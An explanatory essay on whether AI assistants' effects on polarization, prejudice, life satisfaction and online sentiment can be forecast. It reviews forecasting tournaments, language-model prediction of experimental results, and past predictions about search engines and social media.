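# Can anyone forecast how language models will change public attitudes?

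## What exactly is being forecast?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which words are likely to come next. AI assistants, or chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are products that use such a model to converse with people in ordinary language. In the Oxford Internet Institute survey reported in *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) told respondents that chatbots "can hold extended conversations, answer questions, and help with tasks", and asked them to leave out voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri.

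Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, writers have predicted that AI assistants will make politics calmer or angrier, increase or reduce prejudice, and make people happier or lonelier. Most of these predictions are hard to check because the writers rarely say which quantity will change, by how much, and compared with what.

### How many people use assistants

The companies' own user counts are large and somewhat loose. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* gives ChatGPT more than 1 billion weekly users, and by November 2026 the company was reporting more than 1.2 billion, according to Kotran (2026) in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*. Google counts monthly users and reported more than 1 billion for its Gemini app in August (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026). Adding the two figures would be misleading, because many people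 use both apps, and someone who opens an app once a month counts for Google but may not count for OpenAI. OpenAI also seems to have misjudged its growth. It had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced its billionth active user only in the summer, later than it had first expected, according to US outlets cited by CTV News.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, 24% use one every day, and 44% use ChatGPT (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). ChatGPT use was 57% among adults under 50 and 28% among older adults.

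How Americans use chatbots matters for any forecast about attitudes. The most common use is searching for information, which 42% of all adults do. Only 13% get news from a chatbot, 10% use one for emotional support, and 4% for companionship. If chatbots change Americans' political opinions, they must do it through that 13%, or through the larger group who come across politics while looking something up.

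Exposure, meaning whether and how often a person sees content that might change their attitudes, also happens outside the assistants. Google places AI-written summaries above its search results, and Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts their audience at over 2.5 billion people a month. Six in ten Americans told Pew that they read such summaries. Some of them have never used a chatbot.

Enock and Margetts found in December 2025 that 92.7% of their 2,002 British respondents had used a chatbot at least once. But they recruited through Prolific, a website where volunteers sign up for paid studies, and they warn that such people are more comfortable online than the general public. They cite a 2026 study by the pollster Ipsos for the BBC that found 58%, with 35% using one at least weekly. The Ipsos figure is the safer guide to the country as a whole. The Oxford survey is more useful on what regular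 users do. Of these, 31% turn to an assistant at least occasionally for personal or emotional support, and a quarter do so for deep conversation on subjects such as religion, morality or politics.

### The four outcomes

*Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026), a political science preprint, points out that "public opinion" refers both to the beliefs people hold and to the answers they give to imperfect questions. Forecasts can be scored only against the answers, so it helps to know the questions.

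**Polarization** has two common meanings. The first, ideological polarization, is how far apart people's positions on political issues are. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asks people to place themselves on a scale from 1 (government should provide many fewer services) to 7 (many more). If Democrats average 5.2 and Republicans 3.2, the gap is 2 points. Researchers also look at the spread of answers across the whole public, and one measure can change without the other. If voters switch parties to match views they already had, the gap between the parties widens but the overall spread stays the same, because no one's opinion has changed.

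Affective polarization is how much people dislike supporters of the opposing party compared with their own. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 20 scores 55. That score can fall because they warm to the other party or because they cool toward their own, and a forecaster who predicts "less polarization" should say which.

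**Bias** here means prejudice or stereotyping in people, not slant in a model. Explicit bias is what people will state in a survey. The World Values Survey asks how far respondents agree that men make better political leaders than women do. Implicit bias is what psychologists infer from reaction times, most often with the Implicit Association Test. A person sorts words as fast as possible using two keys. In one round "male" shares a key with "career" and "female" with "family", and in another the pairing is reversed. For example, a person might average 700 milliseconds in the first round and 850 in the second, with response times that typically vary by 300. The score is the difference divided by that variation, 150/300, or 0.5, which is conventionally labelled a moderate association. Psychologists dispute what the score means. The same person often gets a different score a few weeks later,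 and scores predict behaviour only weakly.

**Life satisfaction** is a person's own rating of their life. Gallup, a polling company, asks people in most countries to imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they stand on. This rating differs from mood, so someone having a bad day can still answer 7.

**Online sentiment** is the emotional tone of text posted online, as scored by software. One widely used program, VADER, relies on a dictionary of words that human raters scored from −4 to +4. It adds up the scores in a post, adjusts for things like negation and capital letters, and converts the sum s to a score between −1 and +1 with the formula s/√(s² + 15). "Love" has a score of 3.2, so "I love it" comes out at 0.64, while "I hate it" comes out at −0.57. VADER usually misreads sarcasm. Unlike the other three outcomes, online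 sentiment is a measure of texts and gives little direct information about people. If users start asking an assistant to polish their angry posts, the average tone improves even though everyone may be as angry as before.

### Levels and effects

A forecast of a level gives the future value of a quantity, such as "affective polarization will be 55 points in 2030." A forecast of an effect gives the difference between that value and what it would have been without assistants, such as "by 2030, assistants will have raised affective polarization by 5 points."

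level = what would have happened without assistants + effect of assistants

Only the left-hand side can be observed. In an invented country, the gap on the feeling thermometer is 50 points in 2026. Forecasters A and B both expect nothing else to change, but A thinks assistants will add 5 points to the gap and B thinks they will reduce it by 5. Then there is a bitter election that would have pushed the gap to 60 on its own.

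| | Gap in 2030 without assistants | Effect of assistants | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50 | +5 | 55 |
| Forecaster B | 50 | −5 | 45 |
| What happened | 60 | −5 | 55 |

Forecaster A predicts the level in the 2030 survey exactly but is wrong about how assistants affected it, including the direction. Forecaster B misses the level by 10 points despite being entirely right about the assistants' effect. Anyone who scores the two on that survey alone will wrongly trust A over B next time.

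The phrase "without assistants" doesn't specify what people would do instead, and the size of the forecast effect depends on that. Kotran's essay suggests that chatbots may draw people towards better sources if they use them instead of scrolling a social media feed. An hour with an assistant might leave someone's politics less heated than an evening on the feed would, but no different, or even more heated, than an hour of football would.

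Asking users directly does not solve the problem. In the Pew survey, 8% of US adults said that chatbots help their happiness, 5% said that they hurt it and 36% said neither. To answer, respondents had to guess how happy they would have been without chatbots. Comparing users with non-users is not much better. Enock and Margetts asked people to rate chatbots on a slider from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), and regular users scored them nearly 19 points higher than everyone else did, after adjusting for age, gender, education and politics. Using chatbots may have improved their opinion, but it seems at least as likely that people who already liked the idea of chatbots became regular users.

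### What makes a forecast checkable

Many social quantities barely change from year to year, so a forecast can look accurate without any insight. It therefore has to beat a naive benchmark, such as "the same as last year" or "the past trend continues". Suppose average life satisfaction in a country was 6.7 last year, a forecaster predicts 6.4 because of AI assistants, and the figure turns out to be 6.8. The forecast is off by 0.4, a small error on a ten-point scale but larger than the 0.1 error from repeating last year's figure. Forecasting tournaments, which collect predictions and score them afterwards, use such benchmarks. When the forecast is of an effect, the natural benchmark is no effect.

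A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. For example, a forecast might say that if at least half of US adults use an assistant daily by 2030, the thermometer gap will exceed 55 points. In early 2026, 24% used one daily. If that share reaches only 40% by 2030, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Conditional forecasts are useful when people agree about the consequences of AI but disagree about its pace, because they separate the two questions.

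Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as claims about cause. A bitter election, for example, could lead people both to ask assistants about politics every day and to loathe the other party. A forecast that hostility will rise if daily use does would then be correct, even though assistants had caused none of the hostility. Adding a second forecast for the case where daily use stays low does not solve this, because the two cases may differ in many other ways.

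Finally, a forecast needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for which measurement will decide whether it was right. Among Pew's respondents, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. No measurement in 2046 could settle which forecast was right, because nobody has said what would count as negative.

A rule that looks precise can fail too. A 2024 prediction that three quarters of British adults would have used a chatbot by early 2026 would have been right by the Oxford survey's figure of 92.7% and badly wrong by the Ipsos figure of 58%. The criterion has to name the survey, and it should also specify what happens if the question changes. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and put that question only to those who had heard of chatbots. It later changed the question, so the rise it reports,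 from 33% to 49%, mixes real growth with a change of wording. Use surely grew, but people betting on the exact size of the increase would disagree about the result.

### Experiments, and how big is big

No one can observe what the country would be like without AI assistants, so researchers make the comparison on a small scale. They randomly assign people to two groups, treat the groups differently, and attribute the difference in outcomes to the treatment, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else. Three designs are very common in this research.

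In a survey experiment, paid participants do a short task and then answer questions. For example, half might discuss immigration with an assistant for ten minutes while the other half discuss gardening, and then everyone rates the same statements about immigration. The design is cheap and precise, and it measures how one conversation that people were paid to have affects the answers they give minutes later.

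A field experiment randomly varies something in people's ordinary lives over days or months. Researchers might give a random half of a group a free subscription to an assistant, then ask everyone about their life satisfaction after two months. Participants drop out, forget, or use another assistant anyway, which complicates the analysis but also resembles how people behave outside experiments.

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a product for a time, as economists have done with Facebook. If those who stop become happier, the researchers infer that using the product had made them less happy. But quitting for a month may not be the same as never having started, and those who quit still live among friends, journalists and politicians who have not.

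To compare results across thermometers, ladders and reaction times, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of answers in a group. An effect of 0.1 SD means that the treated group's average differs from the other group's by a tenth of that spread. For example, the SD of men's heights within a country is roughly 7 centimetres, so 0.1 SD is 7 millimetres. With an effect of 0.1 SD, a person picked at random from the group with the higher average will score higher than a person picked at random from the other group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the treatment did nothing. With an effect of 0.5 SD, this rises to about 64 times in 100.

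Small effects on individuals can still matter across a billion people, but they are hard to see in national figures. Answers on the life satisfaction ladder have a standard deviation (SD) of about 2 steps, so an effect of 0.1 SD is a fifth of a step. If it affected only the quarter of Americans who use a chatbot daily, the national average would move by about 0.05 steps, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.12 steps in a random survey of 1,000 people.

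## How well have experts, crowds and models forecast social outcomes?

The best evidence on whether anyone can forecast these four outcomes predates ChatGPT. In the spring of 2020, the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues invited social scientists to predict, month by month, how American attitudes and wellbeing would change over the following year. Their paper, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), reported that the scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical rules or members of the public.

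### The two tournaments

The teams forecast 12 monthly series for the United States, covering polarization, bias, life satisfaction and online sentiment, though some of the measures are rougher. Polarization was the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president in Gallup polls, which is a little like affective polarization but depends heavily on who the president is. Two more political series tracked the share of Americans who planned to vote for each party in elections to Congress. Six series used data from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take bias tests, to measure explicit and implicit forms of three biases: against Asian Americans, against African Americans, and in linking men with careers and women with family. The last three were life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion, which software estimated from Twitter posts.

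In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts for the 12 months from May 2020 to April 2021. People with doctorates made 73% of these forecasts. Teams had 39 months of past data, ending in March 2020. The second tournament opened in November 2020, with data through September, and 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts for the six months to April 2021. Teams chose which series to forecast, about four each on average, and could use any method, from a statistical model to a hunch.

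The organisers compared the scientists' forecasts with those of ordinary US residents and with three naive benchmarks, which use no knowledge of psychology, politics or viruses. In June 2020 they paid the residents £3.65 each to look at the same data and fill in the same spreadsheet, and kept usable forecasts from 802 of them. The first benchmark, the historical mean, predicts that future months will look like an average past month. The second, a random walk, starts from the latest figure and adds changes picked at random from past changes. The third fits a straight line to a stretch of past data and extends it.

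### How the scoring worked

An error of 2 means something different on a ten-point ladder than it does in a poll, so the organisers needed a score that ignores units. They used the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = average size of the forecast's errors ÷ average size of the month-to-month changes in the past data

The bottom half is the average error that someone would have made in the past by predicting "same as last month" every month.

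Suppose the approval gap over five months was 80, 82, 81, 83 and 82 points. It changed by 2, 1, 2 and 1 points from month to month, an average of 1.5. Over the next three months the gap is 85, 86 and 84. A forecaster who predicted 84 throughout has errors of 1, 2 and 0, which average 1, so the MASE is 1/1.5, or 0.67. A forecaster who predicted 82 throughout has errors of 3, 4 and 2, which average 3, so the MASE is 2.

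The second forecaster only repeated the last known figure. It scored above 1 because MASE divides a forecast's errors by those of the same method predicting one month ahead and updated every month, while the forecasters had to predict up to a year ahead. If a series wandered at random, the typical error would grow with the square root of the number of months. Repeating the last figure would then be the best possible forecast, but it would still average a MASE of about 2.4 over 12 months (the mean of √1, √2 and so on up to √12), so a score above 1 does not in itself mean that a forecast failed.

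### What happened

The scientists' average MASE was above 1 in nine of the 12 series in the first tournament and in eight in the second, which is weak evidence against them given how the score works. The organisers also compared them with the median score of 1.76 in M4, a large contest between statistical forecasting methods. The scientists did worse than that median in seven series in the first tournament and five in the second, though M4's contestants did not have to forecast during a pandemic.

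The fairest comparison is with the three naive benchmarks, which forecast the same months. The scientists won only if their forecasts were more accurate than each benchmark by a statistically significant margin.

| Outcome | Number of series | Series where scientists beat all three benchmarks, from May 2020 | Same, from November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Support for the parties | 2 | 0 | 0 |
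| Explicit and implicit bias | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Life satisfaction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive and negative emotion online | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 1 | 5 |

All of the scientists' wins were in forecasting bias. Their only win in the first tournament was on explicit gender–career bias, the one bias series they failed to win in the second.

Beating all three naive methods is hard because in any given year one of them is likely to fit the data by luck, and nobody knows in advance which one. The organisers therefore also compared the scientists with the average of the three. On this easier test, the scientists did better in three series in the first tournament and seven in the second, but the Forecasting Collaborative describes their overall margin in the second as small. Even when the organisers kept only the five best forecasts for each series, a simple linear regression had a smaller error about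 half the time.

The scientists forecast polarization better than the average of the benchmarks in the first tournament but worse than that average in the second, when a straight line through past data had about half their error. They tended to underestimate polarization. Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as president in the middle of those six months, and many teams may have expected him to enjoy some goodwill from the other party, but that is a guess.

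The scientists did not clearly outperform the public either, as the two groups' errors across all 12 series were statistically indistinguishable. The scientists did better on life satisfaction, polarization and the two gender–career series. But when the organisers reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods, which can also measure support for no difference, they found substantial evidence of an advantage only for life satisfaction. For eight series, the evidence favoured no difference.

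### Which outcomes were hardest

Politics, negative emotion and bias against African Americans were the hardest to forecast, while positive emotion and gender–career bias were the easiest. The teams underestimated support for both parties, polarization, life satisfaction and negative emotion, and overestimated bias against African Americans.

Poor data doesn't explain why some series were harder to forecast than others. Forecasters struggled with party support, even though those figures came from many nationally representative polls and were among the best data in the set. Several of the bias series were among the easiest to forecast, and their data came from volunteers.

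Volatility explains a bit more. Series that had been more volatile in the past tended to produce larger errors, even though MASE already adjusts for this by dividing errors by the size of past changes. But the relationship was loose, with rank correlations of about 0.2 in the first tournament and between 0.36 and 0.48 in the second.

Some of the difficulty came from events that teams could not have foreseen. The first forecasts used data that ended in March. On 25 May 2020, weeks after the period they covered began, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and enormous protests against racism followed. Bias against African Americans became much easier to forecast in the second tournament, when teams had data from the summer. The Forecasting Collaborative suggests that the protests may explain the change, but calls this explanation speculative.

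### What helped and what didn't

In the first tournament, forecasts that used the historical data were significantly more accurate than the public's, but the 150 of 359 forecasts based on theory or intuition alone were not. Among teams that built statistical models, simpler models did better than complex ones, and accounting for the expected course of the pandemic did not significantly improve accuracy.

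Teams were also more accurate if a member had published research on the subject or had competed in a forecasting tournament before. Teams rated their confidence in each forecast from 1 to 7, but neither these ratings nor their ratings of their own expertise were related to accuracy.

None of these advantages was large. The organisers' full statistical model explained 31% of the variation in accuracy, and most of that was due to which series a team was forecasting. Everything else in the model, including the team's experience, size, publications and methods, accounted for about 4%. Success rarely carried over between tournaments either, with only one of the top teams from the first among the winners of the second.

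After six months, the organisers showed the original teams how their forecasts compared with reality and let them revise. The revised forecasts were clearly better than the originals, but no better than those of teams that had just joined. Both groups had newer data, so the improvement seems to have come from that rather than from the feedback.

The organisers ran a separate project on the quick guesses that experts give to journalists. *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes how 401 scientists from 39 countries estimated in April 2020 how much trust, depression, polarization and other things would rise or fall over the next six months, year and two years. A second wave added 316 scientists and 394 members of the public. The scientists were less confident than the public but no more accurate, and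 this time neither expertise nor experience helped much. *The limits of expert judgment* (Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum, 2023) counts the scientists' awareness of uncertainty in their favour. That awareness doesn't help a government predict whether depression will rise or fall.

### Was a pandemic an unfair test?

One defense of the scientists is that theories from decades of relative stability shouldn't be expected to work during a once-in-a-century health crisis. The timing of the errors supports this. Forecasts normally get worse further into the future, but in the first tournament they got better, with an average MASE of 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six. Many series moved sharply away from their usual range in mid-2020 and then drifted back. The teams had mostly started from the last figures they had seen, from before the sharp movements, so their errors were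 largest at the beginning.

Teams that took part in both tournaments also forecast more accurately once they had new information. Their May 2020 forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021 had an average MASE of 2.54, while their autumn forecasts for the same months averaged 1.99.

The pandemic could explain why the errors were so large, but not why the scientists failed to reliably beat the straight line, the random walk and members of the public, since all of these forecasts covered the same period. The organisers had also picked these outcomes partly because there were theories about how infectious disease and isolation affect prejudice, politics and wellbeing, so this was a good opportunity for knowledge of psychology to improve forecasts. The Forecasting Collaborative also considers whether it had recruited poor forecasters or given them too little incentive. It thinks the first unlikely,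 since many participants were established scholars, but concedes that cash prizes might have helped.

The tournaments can't show how well the same people would have forecast in a calm period. They might have done better, but a forecast of "same as last month" is very hard to beat in calm periods.

Performance in a disrupted period is more relevant to forecasts about AI assistants, because a new technology is also a break with past data. No series from before November 2022 contains information about what happens when a billion people talk to language models. The comparison with the pandemic is imperfect in two ways. COVID-19 changed daily life within weeks, while assistants have spread over several years, so any influence they have has had time to show up in the trends that forecasters extrapolate. That should make levels easier to forecast than they were in 2020. But researchers had studied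 infection and isolation for decades before the pandemic, and have had only a few years to study assistants.

The tournaments also scored forecasts of the level of each series, not of the effect of any one cause. A team could have been right about how isolation affects life satisfaction and still lost because of an election, a vaccine or a change in who was posting on Twitter. So the results are strong evidence that social scientists are poor at forecasting these series, but much weaker evidence about whether they understand what makes the series change.

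### Forecasting experiments

Experts are much better at predicting the results of experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to predict the outcome of a large online experiment in which people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each group had a different incentive, such as a particular rate of pay, a donation to charity or a message about how well others had done. The experts saw the results for three groups and predicted those for the other 15. Their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the real results, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

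The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts, because people's errors partly cancelled out. The tournaments' main scores describe the typical team instead of the average of all the teams' forecasts, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Averaging would have helped in the tournaments too, but the organisers' charts of the teams' smoothed average suggest that the forecasts would still have been poor in most series. DellaVigna and Pope also found that eminent academics did no better than junior ones, and that non-experts were about as good as experts at ranking the 15 groups. However, their results come from a single dull task and provide little evidence about forecasting politics or prejudice.

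Language models can now do something similar for a wide range of experiments. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, *Nature*, 2026) collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with about 119,000 participants and 469 measured effects in total. The researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a description of an imaginary person, including age and party, and the text that one group in the experiment had read. They then asked how that person would answer the survey question, and repeated this for many imaginary people and for each group. The model's forecast of the effect was the difference between the simulated groups' average answers.

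*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the same research by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's forecasts and the real results, which equalled or surpassed that of human forecasters. GPT-4 might have reproduced published results from its training data, so the researchers looked separately at experiments that were still unpublished when its training ended, and found a correlation of 0.90.

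Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, ran a similar contest on one large experiment about emotions, gender and how people judge others. The pooled forecasts of 119 human experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are consecutive generations, so a model's failure at this kind of task may be weak evidence of how its successors will do.

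### What a high correlation leaves out

A correlation measures how well forecasts match the order and proportions of effects, but not their overall size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is double the true effect.

Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that GPT-4's estimates were around twice as big as the real effects. Its errors were therefore roughly as big as the effects themselves, so by that measure it did hardly better than someone who predicts no effect every time. Researchers can correct this by halving the predictions when they have hundreds of past experiments to compare with, but not when nobody has measured that kind of effect before.

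The *Nature* paper is also limited in that its main collection consists of American survey experiments in which people read something and answered questions straight away. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 "megastudies", very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Its forecasts correlated less strongly with the results of these studies, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. Combining its forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that people and the model make different mistakes.

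Simulated people also resemble one another too much. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. All six correctly predicted that richer people are more satisfied, though they somewhat overstated how much satisfaction rises with income. But the spread of predicted answers among people of similar income was 24% to 60% smaller than the real spread. This may not matter much for forecasting average life satisfaction, but it matters a lot for forecasting ideological polarization, because a simulation that makes people too alike starts with too narrow a range of views.

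Describing current opinion is a different skill from predicting how it will change. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to estimate, for 125 countries, what share of their compatriots people believe would give up 1% of their income to fight climate change. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and an ordinary regression was off by 4.8. The models did worse in poorer and less connected countries. Here too, a simple statistical method kept up with a more sophisticated one, but the task was to estimate current perceptions, not to predict change. Powdthavee also cites research finding that how realistically a model describes a population is a poor guide to how accurately it predicts the effects of an intervention.

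Today's best models might well forecast better than the scientists did in 2020. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a July report that AI models have probably reached parity with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. The benchmark covers topics such as markets, conflicts and economic indicators. This result is a good reason to enter AI models in the next tournament on social attitudes, but it doesn't establish that they would match superforecasters on those questions.

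### Why an experiment is easier to predict than a society

The main reason is that an experiment has a comparison group that goes through the same events. If a political scandal widens the thermometer gap, it widens it in both groups, so a forecaster needs to anticipate the scandal to predict the national level but not to predict the experiment's effect.

In an experiment, the forecaster also knows exactly what the treatment is. GPT-4 had the text that participants read, and everyone in the treated group was supposed to read it. A forecast for 2030 requires guessing what assistants will be like, who will use them, for what, and what those people will have stopped doing to make time. The interval is also shorter in a survey experiment, where participants answer before they can talk to their friends, hear the other side or forget what they read.

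Experiments are also plentiful. Researchers had 469 effects to compare with GPT-4's predictions, enough to establish that it ranks treatments well but exaggerates their effects by a factor of about two. The two tournaments had only 12 series, from one country in one very unusual year. Forecasters of AI's effects on society have even less data, because assistants have arrived only once. The closest precedent is the arrival of search engines and social media, about which people made many confident predictions.

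## What was predicted about search engines and social media, and what happened?

People have predicted the political and psychological effects of search engines and social media for about 25 years, and researchers have since tested many of these predictions on real users. Few included a size or a date, so researchers can usually check only whether an effect exists, its direction and its rough size.

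### The filter bubble

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser argued that personalization would confine people to information that already suited them. Google had begun tailoring results for all its users in December 2009. Pariser described two friends who searched for "BP" during the company's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One got investment information and the other got news about the spill. He feared that people would, without noticing, see less and less of what they disagreed with, until citizens no longer shared a set of facts.

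Researchers first tested this by running the same searches from many accounts and comparing the results. In 2013, Aniko Hannak and colleagues did so with 200 volunteers and found that personalization changed about 12% of Google's results on average. The only causes they could detect were the searcher's location and whether the person was logged in to a Google account. But researchers choose the searches in audits like this, and people with opposite politics may not search for the same things.

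*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension, installed by volunteers, to save the results pages from their own Google searches during the 2018 and 2020 US election seasons. *Nature* published the study in 2023, with search data from 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University, where several of the researchers work. The team scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared its links on Twitter) to +1 (only Republicans did), then compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat.

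| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they clicked on in Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the partisan gap in what Google showed people was about the same as the gap between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Differences in what people searched for, and in characteristics such as age, explained most of it. People's browsing was three to four times as partisan as their search results, the opposite of what Pariser expected.

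The few hundred people who let researchers track their browsing may be unusual, and the study gave every article on a site the same score. Still, the prediction that Google Search would create filter bubbles has failed.

### Search rankings and elections

The psychologist Robert Epstein worried instead that a search engine could push everyone in the same direction. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about two candidates and gave their preference before and after researching them on a mock search engine. For some, pages that favoured one candidate came first. Epstein and Robertson found that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that participants could remain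 unaware of the bias.

The 20% is the increase in the number of people who support the favoured candidate. If 100 undecided people split 50–50 beforehand, a 20% shift makes it 60–40. Epstein and Robertson used this to work out how close an election has to be before rankings could decide it:

lead gained = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × shift

If 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, then 80 of every 1,000 voters are online and undecided. With a 20% shift, the bias would change their split from 40–40 to 48–32, a lead of 16 votes, or 1.6% of all voters.

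Epstein (2016), in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, went much further, claiming that Google had "already been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The formula can't support that claim, because it only identifies elections that a biased search engine could swing if the laboratory effect held. Epstein would also have to show that Google's rankings were biased and that the shift in voters' preferences lasted through weeks of advertising, news and conversations with relatives. In the early experiments, Americans chose between candidates for prime minister of Australia, whom they knew almost nothing about. The last experiment was more realistic because it recruited Indian voters during the 2014 national election, but participants still used a mock search engine and gave their answers immediately afterward.

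Robertson, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, later recorded real search results. That work doesn't settle the matter, because a search engine that gave everyone the same slanted results would show no gap between Republicans and Democrats. Robertson and colleagues found that the news sites Google showed people scored slightly left of zero on average, but they caution that zero on their scale isn't neutral, so this isn't evidence of bias. Epstein attached the 2015 paper to *America's Digital Shield*, his December 2023 testimony before a US Senate subcommittee. The laboratory effect looks real, but nobody has shown that it has changed an election.

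### Google and memory

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported four experiments on how search engines affect what people remember in *Google effects on memory*. They concluded that hard questions make people think of computers, and that people who expect to be able to look something up later are worse at remembering it but better at remembering where to find it. Journalists turned this into the claim that Google was weakening our memories.

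Other researchers have mostly tried to repeat the experiment on hard questions. Students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then pressed a key to show whether a word was printed in blue or red. After hard questions, words such as "Google" slowed them down more than words such as "Target" did, presumably because they were already thinking about the internet. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this in a 2018 project that redid 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. They found no significant effect with 104 people, or with 234 after a second round of recruitment. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the p-values as 0.26 and 0.45, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

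Betsy Sparrow had not answered the replicators' requests for materials, but she objected once they had published. She wrote that they had shown each word too often, used computer words from 2006, and asked people to memorize a six-digit number once per block of words instead of before every word. A group in Berlin then fixed those problems and reran the experiment (*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*). People took 71 milliseconds longer to respond to computer words than to other words after easy questions, and 4 milliseconds less after hard ones, the opposite of the original pattern. The results were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

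None of this tests the more interesting claim, that people forget what they expect to look up, and the evidence for that is mixed. KQED's *Recent Studies on the Google Effect Add to Evidence* describes researchers reporting repeated failures with similar memory experiments, followed by newer studies that support the effect. McGill University's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* is sceptical. Even if the effect is real, someone who remembers which folder holds a fact instead of the fact itself has used their memory differently, and these experiments didn't test whether people's memories have got worse overall.

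### Social media and democracy

Other predictions were hopeful. In February 2011 Wael Ghonim, a Google employee who ran a Facebook page that helped start Egypt's uprising, told CNN that to liberate a society you only had to give it the internet. Two years later the Egyptian army overthrew the country's first freely elected president, and in a 2015 talk Ghonim said he had been wrong. Tunisia's new democracy lasted until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, has reported a decline in global freedom every year since 2006.

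But social media could have helped democracy while other forces did more harm, so the number of democracies doesn't isolate its effect. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova tried to measure its effect on protests in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), a study of VK, a Russian social network similar to Facebook. VK's founder first invited fellow students from his university in St Petersburg, so the site caught on earlier in their home cities. The researchers used these chance differences to compare otherwise similar cities, and estimated that 10% more VK users in a city led to 19% more people at the protests of 2011.

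Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied the spread of 3G mobile internet across 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. People's approval of their government fell when 3G arrived, but only where the state did not censor the internet. In Europe, 3G also helped populist parties.

So Ghonim was partly right. Social media made it easier to protest and harder for governments to stay popular, but neither is the same as democracy. Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, argues that social media was democratizing after all, because it ended elites' control over which opinions were heard, and many popular opinions turned out to be populist or culturally conservative. On that view, many who celebrated in 2011 got the change they asked for and disliked the result.

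### Echo chambers

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that the internet would let people filter out everything they disagreed with, and that like-minded groups would then talk one another into more extreme views. An echo chamber forms when users choose what they see, and a filter bubble when an algorithm chooses for them, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

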